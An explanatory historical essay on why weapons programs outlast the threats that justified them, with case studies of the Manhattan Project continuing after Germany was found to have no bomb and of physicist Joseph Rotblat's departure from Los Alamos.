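# Why weapons programs outlast the enemy threat that justified them

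## What it means for a threat to disappear and a program to persist

Governments usually justify a new weapon by pointing to an enemy, and often to a weapon they believe the enemy is building. Some of these programs have continued after the enemy's weapon proved not to exist or the enemy was gone. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, whose scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of an Allied intelligence team called the Alsos Mission, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Race for the Bomb*). Work on the American bomb continued, and nine months later the United States dropped two on Japan.

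A program's justifying threat is the enemy, or the enemy capability, that its backers gave as the reason for starting or funding it. A program persists if it continues after those in charge have good evidence that this threat is gone. The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, but the Americans did not know that, so American work on the bomb in 1943 and most of 1944 does not count as persistence. Termination means ending a program outright. A government that buys fewer missiles than it planned, or spreads the spending over more years, has not terminated the program.

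Termination in this sense is rare. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) found few cases and attributed this to how unpleasant and politically difficult it is to end a program. This scarcity makes explanations of persistence harder to test, because the natural test is to compare programs that continued with programs that stopped.

### Four ways a threat can go

Sometimes the threat was never what people feared, as with the German bomb and the "missile gap." After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American politicians warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Late that year the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*,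 and the United States never had fewer than they did during the supposed gap. Part of the error arose because the public compared analysts' estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could deploy with the number the United States actually planned to deploy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

A rival can also give up the weapon while remaining a rival, as the United States did when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. The other side then has to decide whether to believe it. Argentina and Brazil each had to make this decision about the other. Both began programs in the 1970s that could eventually have produced nuclear weapons, and in 1990 they jointly declared that they would abandon them. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) reports the usual explanation, that the two governments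 recognised that neither threatened the other. But they had not fought a war since 1828, so the lack of a threat does not explain very well why they stopped in 1990 and not ten years earlier, or why they started.

A threat ends most drastically when the state that posed it collapses and visibly ceases to exist, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

Finally, a rival may fall far behind. It still exists and may still be hostile and working on the weapon, but it has no prospect of getting ahead soon. This ending is the hardest to pin down, because no single event marks it and the gap can always narrow again. Officials on the leading side can read the rival's lag as a reason to slow down, or as proof that their own program is working and must continue. The missile gap turned out to be such a case. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the incoming Kennedy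 administration learned that there was no gap and that the United States was, if anything, ahead.

### The enemy's weapon and the enemy

Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, says a state poses a threat when it has both the intention and the capability to attack, invade or coerce another. A state can have one without the other. In November 1944 Germany had no atomic capability, but it was still fighting and so was Japan. After 1991 the Soviet government was gone, but thousands of its warheads remained in Russia. "The threat has gone" can therefore be true of a weapon but false of the enemy that might have had it, or the reverse.

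Which of these matters depends on what the program was for. Goudsmit's finding removed the purpose of the Manhattan Project if that purpose was to deter a German atomic bomb, but it removed only one of the reasons for haste if the purpose was to win the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes, describes a gradual shift in the goal from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon and from Germany to Japan. In South Africa, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his country had built its bombs because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola. That threat did not involve a rival's bomb, so the test of whether it had ended was a ceasefire and a troop withdrawal.

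The first step in any case is to establish what the program's backers originally said it was for, in their own words. Otherwise, anyone can claim that the threat has vanished or persisted by defining it more narrowly or broadly afterwards.

### Four explanations of persistence

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no decision can recover. If sunk costs keep programs going, officials will be more reluctant to stop a program the more they have spent on it, whatever the weapon is now worth. But a sensible official will often be more reluctant too, because less remains to be spent. Suppose a bomb costs $10 billion in all, and the threat disappears after the government has spent $8 billion. The official should ignore the $8 billion and compare the remaining $2 billion with what a finished bomb is now worth. If the bomb is still worth $3 billion for some other purpose, finishing it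 makes sense, although nobody would have started the program for a return of $3 billion. If it is worth $1 billion, finishing it loses another $1 billion.

A nearly complete program usually has heavy spending behind it and little left to pay, so it is likely to continue whether officials are swayed by past spending or consider only the remaining cost. Detecting sunk-cost thinking requires holding the remaining cost fixed while varying past spending, which psychologists can do in experiments but historians mostly cannot. Wallander raises a similar problem about alliances. Institutions are hard to create and easier to maintain, which gives their members a reason to keep them, but this cannot fully explain why alliances last, since the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, had the same advantage and dissolved.

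The second explanation concerns a program's constituency, the people and bodies whose jobs, budgets, careers or votes depend on it. Sagan finds that three kinds of actor recur in the histories of nuclear programs: the state's nuclear laboratories and reactor officials, units within the armed forces (often the air force), and politicians whose party or public wants the bomb. In his account, scientists favour a new weapon because it is technically exciting and brings their laboratory money and prestige. They find a military sponsor, and together they win over politicians, partly by encouraging an extreme view of the foreign threat. *The American Warfare State*, a book on the domestic politics of military spending, presents evidence that members of Congress press for defence spending when their districts depend on the military industry, whatever their own national security goals.

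If constituencies explain why weapons programs persist, a program's survival should depend mainly on the jobs and budgets tied to it. A program with factories in many districts should outlast its threat more often than an equally expensive one with few workers and no supporters in the legislature, and news that the threat has shrunk should make little difference to either. Realist political scientists, who explain what states do mainly by the dangers they face, offer a serious rival view. They accept that bureaucracies fight for their own interests, but hold that these fights settle only details, such as whether a country builds 500 missiles or 1,000, while the threat determines the basic decision.

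A replacement rationale is a new reason given for a program once the first no longer holds. In his domestic account of nuclear programs, Sagan calls them "solutions looking for a problem". If a program relies on replacement rationales, its stated reason should change while its size, design and schedule stay much the same. Prestige can also be a replacement, since a bomb may symbolize a nation's modernity, a motive that Sagan treats as a separate model. Foreign Policy In Focus, a critic of American defence budgets, complained around 2000 that all the military branches were still developing Cold War-type weapons long after the threat behind them had disappeared. It partly blamed the Pentagon's official strategy of preparing to fight two regional wars at once, but gave more weight to entrenched bureaucracy.

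But a new reason can also be a good one. Wallander's work on NATO, the Western alliance formed against the Soviet Union, contains a way to check whether it is. She separates assets that suit only one purpose from assets that suit many. An overseas naval base is useful after its enemy has gone only if a new problem arises in the same place, whereas an aircraft carrier can sail elsewhere. She reasons that if NATO had really taken on new work after the Cold War, it would have shed the assets it had built specifically against the Soviet Union and put its general ones to new uses. Keeping the Soviet-specific assets and using them for new problems would have counted against her account. The same check works for weapons. If officials announce a new purpose but don't change the design, numbers and deployment to suit it, they probably decided to keep the weapon first and found the purpose afterward.

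The last explanation is reasonable caution. Evidence about an enemy is usually incomplete, rivals lie, and there may be a second enemy. A government may therefore keep a capability as a hedge, in case the threat returns or was misjudged. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite uses "nuclear hedging" for a strategy between pursuing a bomb and giving up the effort. If caution explains why a program persists, the program should continue while there is real uncertainty about the threat and wind down as the evidence improves. It should also become cheaper over time, because a government that only wants a hedge can keep its laboratories and designs and stop producing weapons. Caution is therefore a poor explanation for production at the old rate, unless another enemy requires it.

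These explanations can overlap. A constituency may supply the replacement rationale, and a sincere hedge may win support more easily because a factory depends on it. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which responds to Sagan with several historical cases, concludes that domestic politics and norms significantly influence nuclear policy but that security considerations shape both. If so, a constituency should find it harder to sustain a program as the threat becomes less believable, and the effects of the constituency and the threat will be difficult to separate.

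### What evidence separates them

Counts of money and missiles seldom settle whether a program has outlasted its threat. Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap that turned out not to exist, and he backed the new Minuteman missile anyway, as the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* records. That looks like persistence, but the budget papers complicate the picture. The government already had 600 Minutemen on order when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed 100 more in the 1963 budget. According to Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, the Air Force wanted 600 more, and McNamara's plan would have slowed production. A table in McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* shows the main Minuteman force rising to 900 over several years, with an alternative of 2,300.

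Each explanation can explain part of this case. The Air Force's request fits the view that constituencies keep programs going, since the Air Force had gained from high estimates of Soviet strength. McNamara's slower rate fits the view that caution fades as evidence improves. A realist could say that the threat that justified the program never went away, because the Soviet Union was still a nuclear-armed enemy, and that the missile gap affected only the number of missiles. Choosing among these explanations requires evidence of how the decision was made.

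The first question is when people knew the truth about a threat, and the answer can differ from person to person. President Eisenhower's administration had photographs from U-2 spy planes showing how few missiles the Soviets had, but could not say so publicly without revealing the flights. A senator who voted for more missiles in 1960 may have sincerely believed in the missile gap, while a White House official who stayed silent knew better. Even the Defense Department only began telling Congress in January 1960 what the Soviets would probably build, rather than what they theoretically could.

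Private papers matter because public explanations are weak evidence. Sagan objects that the standard security account of nuclear weapons relies on leaders' own statements of why they acted and on a match in time between a threat and a decision. Leaders have an interest in saying that they served the nation, and a historian can easily produce the match by starting from the decision and searching backwards for a threat that "must" have caused it. A historian can explain restraint the same way, by finding a program that ended and looking for a danger that had just receded. Levite (2019) likewise asks for good primary data and for attention to other explanations of what a nuclear program appears to be doing.

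India's first nuclear test is Sagan's main example of a weapons decision explained by domestic politics. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and on the security account India responded with its own test in 1974. American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test within four or five years, but there is no sign that India began a crash program. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of the cost, while the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Homi Bhabha, lobbied for one and said it would take 18 months. Bhabha's successor stopped preparations even for a "peaceful" explosion. After he died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb turned to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who approved the test. Nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly learned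 of the test ten days beforehand, and the foreign minister was told 48 hours beforehand. Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular when the test took place, and public support for her rose by a third in the following month.

Sagan does not claim to have proved a domestic motive. Gandhi asked no questions at the decisive secret meetings and never explained her approval, so there is no record of her reasons. But a government that feared attack would normally have consulted its generals, and their absence is better evidence of her motive than any speech about China would be.

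The third kind of evidence is what officials did when new information arrived. Someone acting from caution should want to know whether the threat is real, pay for better intelligence, and revise the plan when it comes in. Someone protecting a program has reason to avoid the question or keep quoting the older estimate. Similarly, DeLeon's remedy for long-lived programs was to give agencies enough internal incentive to evaluate their own work and end what was deficient.

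Persistence is not necessarily a mistake, and NATO, though an alliance and not a weapons program, is a useful warning against assuming that it is. Many scholars in the early 1990s expected NATO to fall apart once the Soviet threat had gone. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, notes that organisations tend strongly to preserve themselves, but that NATO lasts only as long as its members want it to. Some three decades after the Warsaw Pact ended, Russia invaded Ukraine, which NATO (2022), not a neutral judge, saw as reaffirming the alliance's worth. Wallander had already pointed out how easy it is to conclude that members thought an institution worth preserving simply because they preserved it. Whether the members were right to keep the alliance in 1995 depends on what they could have known about Russia then, and on what they had to give up to wait and see.

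## The Manhattan Project after the German bomb proved not to exist

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom. Physicists in several countries soon saw that each split might release enough neutrons to cause more, and that such a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Some of those most worried about a German bomb had fled Hitler and knew the German physicists personally. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, drafted the warning that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which had little effect at first. According to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*, the US government spent only about $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, doubted that a bomb was worth a great effort.

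British scientists changed their minds about the bomb after two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that it needed much less enriched uranium (uranium with more of the rare form that sustains a chain reaction) than people had thought, and that either the United States or Germany could build one. Their estimate was too low, but it was persuasive. America's entry into the war in December 1941 "galvanized" the project, in the words of *Piles of piles* (2020). By the summer of 1942, Vannevar Bush wanted an all-out program and believed that the Germans might be ahead. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

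Fear of a German bomb was never the only stated reason for the project. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes a March 1942 memorandum in which Bush told Roosevelt that the bomb might decide the war, and also that it would be "exceedingly serious" if the enemy had it first. That October the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, ordered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to produce the weapon as early as possible to end the war. But fear of Germany explains the hurry. Bush and Conant had known for two years that a bomb might be a powerful weapon, and had not thought this reason enough to hurry.

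### How far the Germans got

The German army set up its own uranium program in 1939, and about a hundred scientists eventually joined it, according to The New York Review of Books. In February 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told a meeting of officials in Berlin that enough of the right kind of uranium would explode with an "utterly unimaginable effect". The army still decided against a major effort. Wellerstein writes that it thought a bomb was feasible but would be slow, costly and risky to build, and that it expected to win the war soon anyway. According to the New York Review commentary, the army gave up the work because it could see that the war would not end quickly. On either account, officials judged that a bomb would come too late to matter. They handed the research to a civilian council and never built the plants a bomb would have required.

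The research went badly as well. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down, and Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from a test on impure graphite that graphite would not work. The Germans therefore relied on heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged and bombed. Heisenberg insisted on an inferior reactor design and took most of the uranium for it. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago ran in December 1942. The last German reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch, had not run when the Americans found it in April 1945. Koeth (2019), in *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle*, says that its 664 uranium cubes had come very close.

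Koeth blames the German failure on bad management and arrogance. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, thinks Germany's lack of the necessary industry matters more than what Heisenberg understood. This seems right, since even with a working reactor, the Germans would have had no factory to make bomb material. The dates don't fit the idea of a race well, because the German army turned down a large program several months before Bush recommended an American one.

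### What the Allies knew, and when

British intelligence had some hints in 1942. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a senior Norwegian at the heavy-water plant told the British that it was shipping to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, and the British did not share this with Washington. Arnold Kramish claimed in a 1986 book that the British spy Paul Rosbaud had reported the German decision, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls his documentation thin. Shipments to only two addresses suggest research rather than production, but American work was also still mostly research that summer, so a cautious analyst could not have concluded much.

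According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the Americans assumed, unless they had definite knowledge to the contrary, that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the Manhattan Project, warned that in a long war the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" of German atomic bombs. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were doing only small-scale research, but the Americans wanted to verify this themselves.

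The Alsos Mission was set up to find out how far Germany had progressed toward an atomic bomb. Because of secrecy, ordinary military intelligence officers could not be told about atomic energy and so did not know what to look for. In the autumn of 1943 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested a separate intelligence team under the Manhattan Project, which would follow the advancing armies and question scientists. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific chief, knew many of the German physicists but almost nothing about the American work, so he could not give it away.

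Two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, told the team that a German bomb would take at least a decade, if the Germans were working on one at all. In Paris in August 1944, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory the Germans had used, said they had made little progress, though many on the team did not entirely trust him. The best evidence came from Strasbourg in November. The captured scientists there would not talk, but HistoryNet recounts that Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers and based his conclusion about the German bomb on them.

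Alsos continued into Germany in February 1945, by then also trying to keep German scientists and uranium from the Soviets. On 15 March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a uranium works north of Berlin, in the planned Soviet zone. In late April and early May the team captured Hahn, Heisenberg and most of the other leading physicists. Near Stassfurt it also found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore, most of the supply in Europe. Groves told Marshall that this seemed to rule out "definitely" any German use of an atomic bomb.

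Groves treated the question of a German bomb as closed about five months after Goudsmit did. Stimson's department had good evidence in November and something close to proof in April, both well before August. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's summary of Wellerstein's study, the Allies' knowledge grew gradually. That makes it harder to accuse officials of ignoring a single decisive report, but it also means they had several occasions, over more than a year, to ask what the news implied for their own program.

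Few people were in a position to question whether the project should continue without a German bomb to counter. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, also commanded Alsos, the mission investigating German atomic research, and controlled what the laboratories heard. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944 once he saw that Germany posed no atomic threat, but he could not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. Congress knew almost nothing about the project, and Harry Truman learned that it was building an atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

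### How much of the money was gone

Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 was based on a report that itemised costs of about half a billion dollars. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, according to Atomic Archive, and its direct workforce peaked at more than 125,000. Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023) shows that spending then fell through 1945. It fell because the plants had been built, not because of a decision to slow down. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on building plants and other one-off costs.

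By the time of the Strasbourg find in late November 1944, the Manhattan Project had spent an estimated $1 billion, roughly half of its eventual $2 billion. The estimate is based on later figures. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) wrote that he had told a House subcommittee in mid-February that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and employed 120,000 people. Wellerstein puts the total at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, which implies spending of about $65 million a month after Patterson's testimony. At that rate, some $170 million of the $1.2 billion would have been spent between late November and mid-February.

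Patterson's round figure was probably low. Wellerstein's average of $2.5 million a day for 1944 implies more than $900 million for that year, so a total of $1.2 billion would leave less than $300 million for everything before 1944, when contractors were already building enormous factories in Tennessee and Washington State. If the project had spent $1.2 billion by November, the share was about 60 per cent. A fair estimate is between half and two-thirds. Stopping could no longer have saved most of the cost, but $700 million to $900 million was still unspent.

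### From Germany to Japan

By the time Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, the project's leaders had been thinking about Japan for a year and a half. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, meeting with Bush, Conant and Groves present, discussed where to use the first bomb. According to Groves's summary, the general view was that the best target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific island. One member suggested Tokyo, but the others wanted deep water, so that a bomb that failed to explode would be hard to salvage. They chose the Japanese because they thought them less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud.

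The committee avoided Germany because it feared a German bomb, so the threat that had started the project also helped turn the weapon toward Japan, which had no significant atomic program. Makhijani adds that later in 1943 the project chose the B-29 as its bomber, an aircraft the Army Air Forces never intended for Europe, and that he found no plans for using the bomb on Germany. He interviewed surviving scientists in 1995, including Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. Bethe was "amazed" to hear of the committee's discussion because he had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target.

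The documents fit a gradual drift toward Japan as the target better than a firm decision. IEER, Makhijani's research institute, calls the meeting a targeting decision, but his own 1995 article described it as a blue-sky exercise and his evidence as fragmentary. The choice of the B-29 is also ambiguous evidence, because the head of the Army Air Forces insisted that an American aircraft carry the bomb and the main alternative was British. In April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan", but by then no other target remained. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) holds that the project was at first directed mainly against Germany.

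In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park and agreed in writing that a finished bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", with a warning that the bombing would continue until they surrendered. About three days later Roosevelt asked Bush whether to use the bomb on Japan or only test it in America and threaten Japan with it. Bush replied that they could postpone the question, and Roosevelt agreed. Bernstein finds no reliable sign that Roosevelt discussed it again with anyone in the months before his death. The Hyde Park wording could not have restrained anybody, because American officials misfiled their copy and did not see the terms until late June 1945.

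The evidence from Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb changed little, because the officials who received it already thought of the bomb as a weapon for the Pacific. Truman inherited this assumption. Stimson's committee on atomic policy, which Truman approved in spring 1945, discussed how to use the bomb but barely discussed whether to. Bush had thought that question premature in September 1944, and by May 1945 nobody in authority was asking it. The intended target also changed from a fleet to cities. Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* traces the assumption that cities would be the target to Los Alamos in 1943–44.

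Work on the bomb sped up after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed up the project than between the surrender and the bomb's use. In July, after the first test, he suggested to Groves that they use the uranium from the bomb meant for Hiroshima to make several bombs of a more efficient design. Groves refused, according to Wellerstein, because it would take time.

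### The Byrnes memorandum

Some of the hurry had to do with Congress. The War Department had hidden the project's costs in other budgets, and by early 1945 members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that Congress would investigate nothing if the project succeeded and would investigate nothing else if it failed. In February, Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that approved military spending, told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson could say little, because he had told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He proposed to calm Engel with a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, roads and housing.

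On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed Roosevelt's Office of War Mobilization, warned the president in writing that the Manhattan Project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. He added that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit it had failed, and he proposed a review by outside scientists.

Historians often cite Byrnes's March memorandum as evidence that officials had to use the bomb to justify its cost. Makhijani reads it this way, and quotes a biographer of Byrnes who says that Byrnes later wanted to use the bomb quickly to "show results". But in the memorandum Byrnes asked for an independent check, which might have led officials to cut the project back. He was worried that the bomb would not work, and did not discuss Germany.

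Roosevelt passed the memorandum to Stimson, and the two discussed it over lunch on 15 March. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) reprints Stimson's diary entry, with Byrnes's name removed, in which he called it "rather a jittery and nervous memorandum and rather silly". The memorandum had asked for outside judgment, but Stimson answered it with a list of the scientists already working on the project, four of them Nobel laureates. He and Roosevelt then talked about how to control the weapon after the war.

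It is hard to say how much the fear of an investigation influenced anyone. Stimson dismissed the warning, and he did not have to run for election. Bernstein gives the pressure more weight in Truman's case. As a senator, Truman had wanted to look into the project and had written to Stimson that any waste would be the War Department's responsibility. As president, he would have had to explain to voters why he had given away or left unused a weapon that had cost $2 billion. Bernstein counts this, along with Truman's reliance on Roosevelt's advisers, among several things that discouraged him from rethinking what he had inherited.

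### Was the war with Japan reason enough?

One objection to saying that the Manhattan Project outlasted its justification is that the United States was still at war with Japan. Stimson made this case in 1947. He wrote that Japan had some five million men under arms and showed no sign of surrendering unconditionally, that the army planned to invade in November, and that he had heard the fighting might last until late 1946 and cost over a million American casualties (a figure historians have since disputed). He also wrote that the purpose had always been to make a weapon and use it. On this view, the absence of a German bomb removed only one of the project's two reasons.

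The decision to finish the bomb can be explained without sunk-cost reasoning, because the remaining cost was small compared with the cost of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the bomb at $20 billion through August 1945 and the whole war at about $3.3 trillion, both in 1996 dollars. At the war's average daily cost, the entire project equaled about eight days of the war, and the part still unpaid in November 1944 equaled three or four. Even if the Pacific war alone cost half as much per day, an official who ignored all past spending could sensibly have finished the bomb if he thought it would shorten the war by a couple of weeks.

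The military also made real preparations to use the bomb against Japan, which counts against the view that Japan was merely a replacement justification for the project. The Army Air Forces began modifying B-29s in September 1943, more than a year before the Strasbourg findings, and eventually modified 46. It also trained a special unit to fly them from the island of Tinian, within range of Japan.

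Yet Japan posed no atomic threat, and everyone involved knew it. "We never worried that the Japanese would have the bomb," Rotblat told Makhijani. While a German bomb seemed possible, stopping or even pausing might have let Hitler get one first, and almost anything was worth doing to prevent that. Against Japan, delay meant continuing a war that the Allies were winning by other means. Stimson wrote that the military's plans for defeating Japan did not rely on the bomb. So the war with Japan was a good reason to finish, but a much weaker reason to finish regardless of the consequences, in total secrecy and without a review. Wellerstein points out that a delay of a few months could easily have meant that no bombs were ready before an invasion or the end of the war, which is why speed mattered so much.

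It also seems unlikely that the threat from Japan alone would have started the project. In 1942 the Germans judged the bomb a poor investment even though they were fighting several great powers, and Bush and Conant had leaned the same way until the British warned them about Germany. Wellerstein suggests that it suited officials, at times, to blur the change of purpose and stress the project's early history, since building a bomb out of fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than what came later.

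Some historians see a third motive, which was to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) by Gar Alperovitz, which Bernstein discusses, argued that this motive was central to the bombing of Japan. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes Rufus Miles on the officials who saw a chance to end the war before the Soviets could claim a share in occupying Japan. Rotblat said he heard Groves say as early as 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The documents better support Bernstein's more moderate view that ending the war quickly was the main aim, and that impressing Moscow was a further advantage that gave officials one less reason to look for alternatives. Roosevelt and Stimson discussed what they might ask of the Soviets in return for atomic information on the last day of 1944, weeks after the Strasbourg find.

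By the summer of 1945, the plants were producing bomb material steadily. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) estimates that they would have yielded enough uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb by mid-September, though the army would more likely have put it into implosion bombs, which compress their material and need less of it. Japan's surrender in August removed the last enemy that had justified the work, which makes the Soviet motive for continuing it easier to see. Spending and staff then fell quickly, but the project still spent about $300 million in 1946, or $25 million a month, a quarter of its 1944 peak, before a civilian commission took over in January 1947.

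In the April 1945 memorandum that named Japan as the target, Groves also wrote that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Two days later Stimson told Truman that other nations would eventually be able to make the bomb. Americans were once again building atomic weapons partly because of a bomb that another country might make. Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union did build one, which it first tested in 1949.

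## The scientists who left the bomb project, and those who stayed

A few physicists refused from the start to work on the atomic bomb, including Max Born and Lise Meitner (Marnham, *Shadow of the Bomb*). Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, mainly because he thought radar mattered more to winning the war, though he visited as a consultant (Lamperti, *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, 2012). As far as historians know, only Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb.

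Rotblat was a Polish physicist who saw early in 1939 that splitting uranium might make an explosive. At first he tried to put the idea out of his mind. That August he asked his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the rough calculations and said that he would not do it, but that Rotblat must follow his own conscience. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland. Rotblat, back in Liverpool, proposed bomb experiments to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He thought that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, he said that fear of the Germans was the only reason he ever worked on the weapon.

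Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 with James Chadwick's British team. The size of the American effort almost immediately eased his fear of a German bomb. If the United States was still far from a bomb with its industry intact, Germany was unlikely to be close. But he could not rule out a German shortcut, so he stayed.

### Groves's remark about the Soviets

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from the essay Rotblat published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at the home of the Chadwicks, with whom he lodged at first. General Groves, who used to dine there when he visited, said that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory.

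Rotblat did not always report Groves's remark about subduing the Soviets in the same words. In his essay he calls this "the real purpose" of the bomb, but warns that he is giving the meaning and perhaps not the exact words. In a version that Lamperti quotes, it is "the whole purpose", while Rotblat told Sherwin that Groves had called it one purpose of the project. The wording matters because many officials might have agreed in 1944 that a bomb would be useful against Moscow later. If Groves thought this was the whole purpose, the German threat had stopped mattering to him eight months before the Alsos team settled the question at Strasbourg.

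Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. This fits the stronger version, but he was speaking at a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty during the Cold War, when a general had good reason to sound vigilant. The historian Barton Bernstein questioned Rotblat's memory of Groves's remark, and Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, has suggested that Groves may have been testing a foreigner's loyalty. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

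Rotblat stayed for another eight months after the dinner. During that time Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, often came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, and sometimes talked about the arms race he foresaw between East and West. Late in life Rotblat told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that the dinner had shocked him, but that he left because of the news about Germany.

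### The request to leave

Rotblat said that Chadwick told him in October 1944 of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin was surprised by the date, since Alsos did not reach Strasbourg until November, but Rotblat was sure of it. He may well have been right, because British intelligence had taken much the same view since early that year and Chadwick headed the British mission. Rotblat asked to leave soon afterwards.

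Chadwick took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. The agents who compiled it claimed that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Poland and parachute into Soviet-held territory with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting a woman in Santa Fe to help her with a private trouble, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. But the agents had put dates to the conversations they invented, and Rotblat could show that several were impossible.

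De Silva admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The New York Review contributor says that security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a partly true reason, that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. (He learned the following spring that the Nazis had murdered her.) His colleagues gave him a party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

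### How far the account holds

Most of this story rests on what Rotblat wrote and said four decades later. Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, found that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with parts of it. The clearest conflict concerns his documents. Rotblat wrote that he had packed them all, including research notes and letters, in a box that Chadwick helped him put on the train from Washington to New York. By his account, the box was missing when he arrived and he never got it back. Yet his archive in Cambridge holds many of his personal papers from Los Alamos.

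Perhaps some papers travelled separately, or somebody returned them, or he misremembered. The box has no bearing on why he left, but if he was wrong about it, he could also have been wrong about the month of a conversation or the wording of a dinner remark, for both of which he is the main witness.

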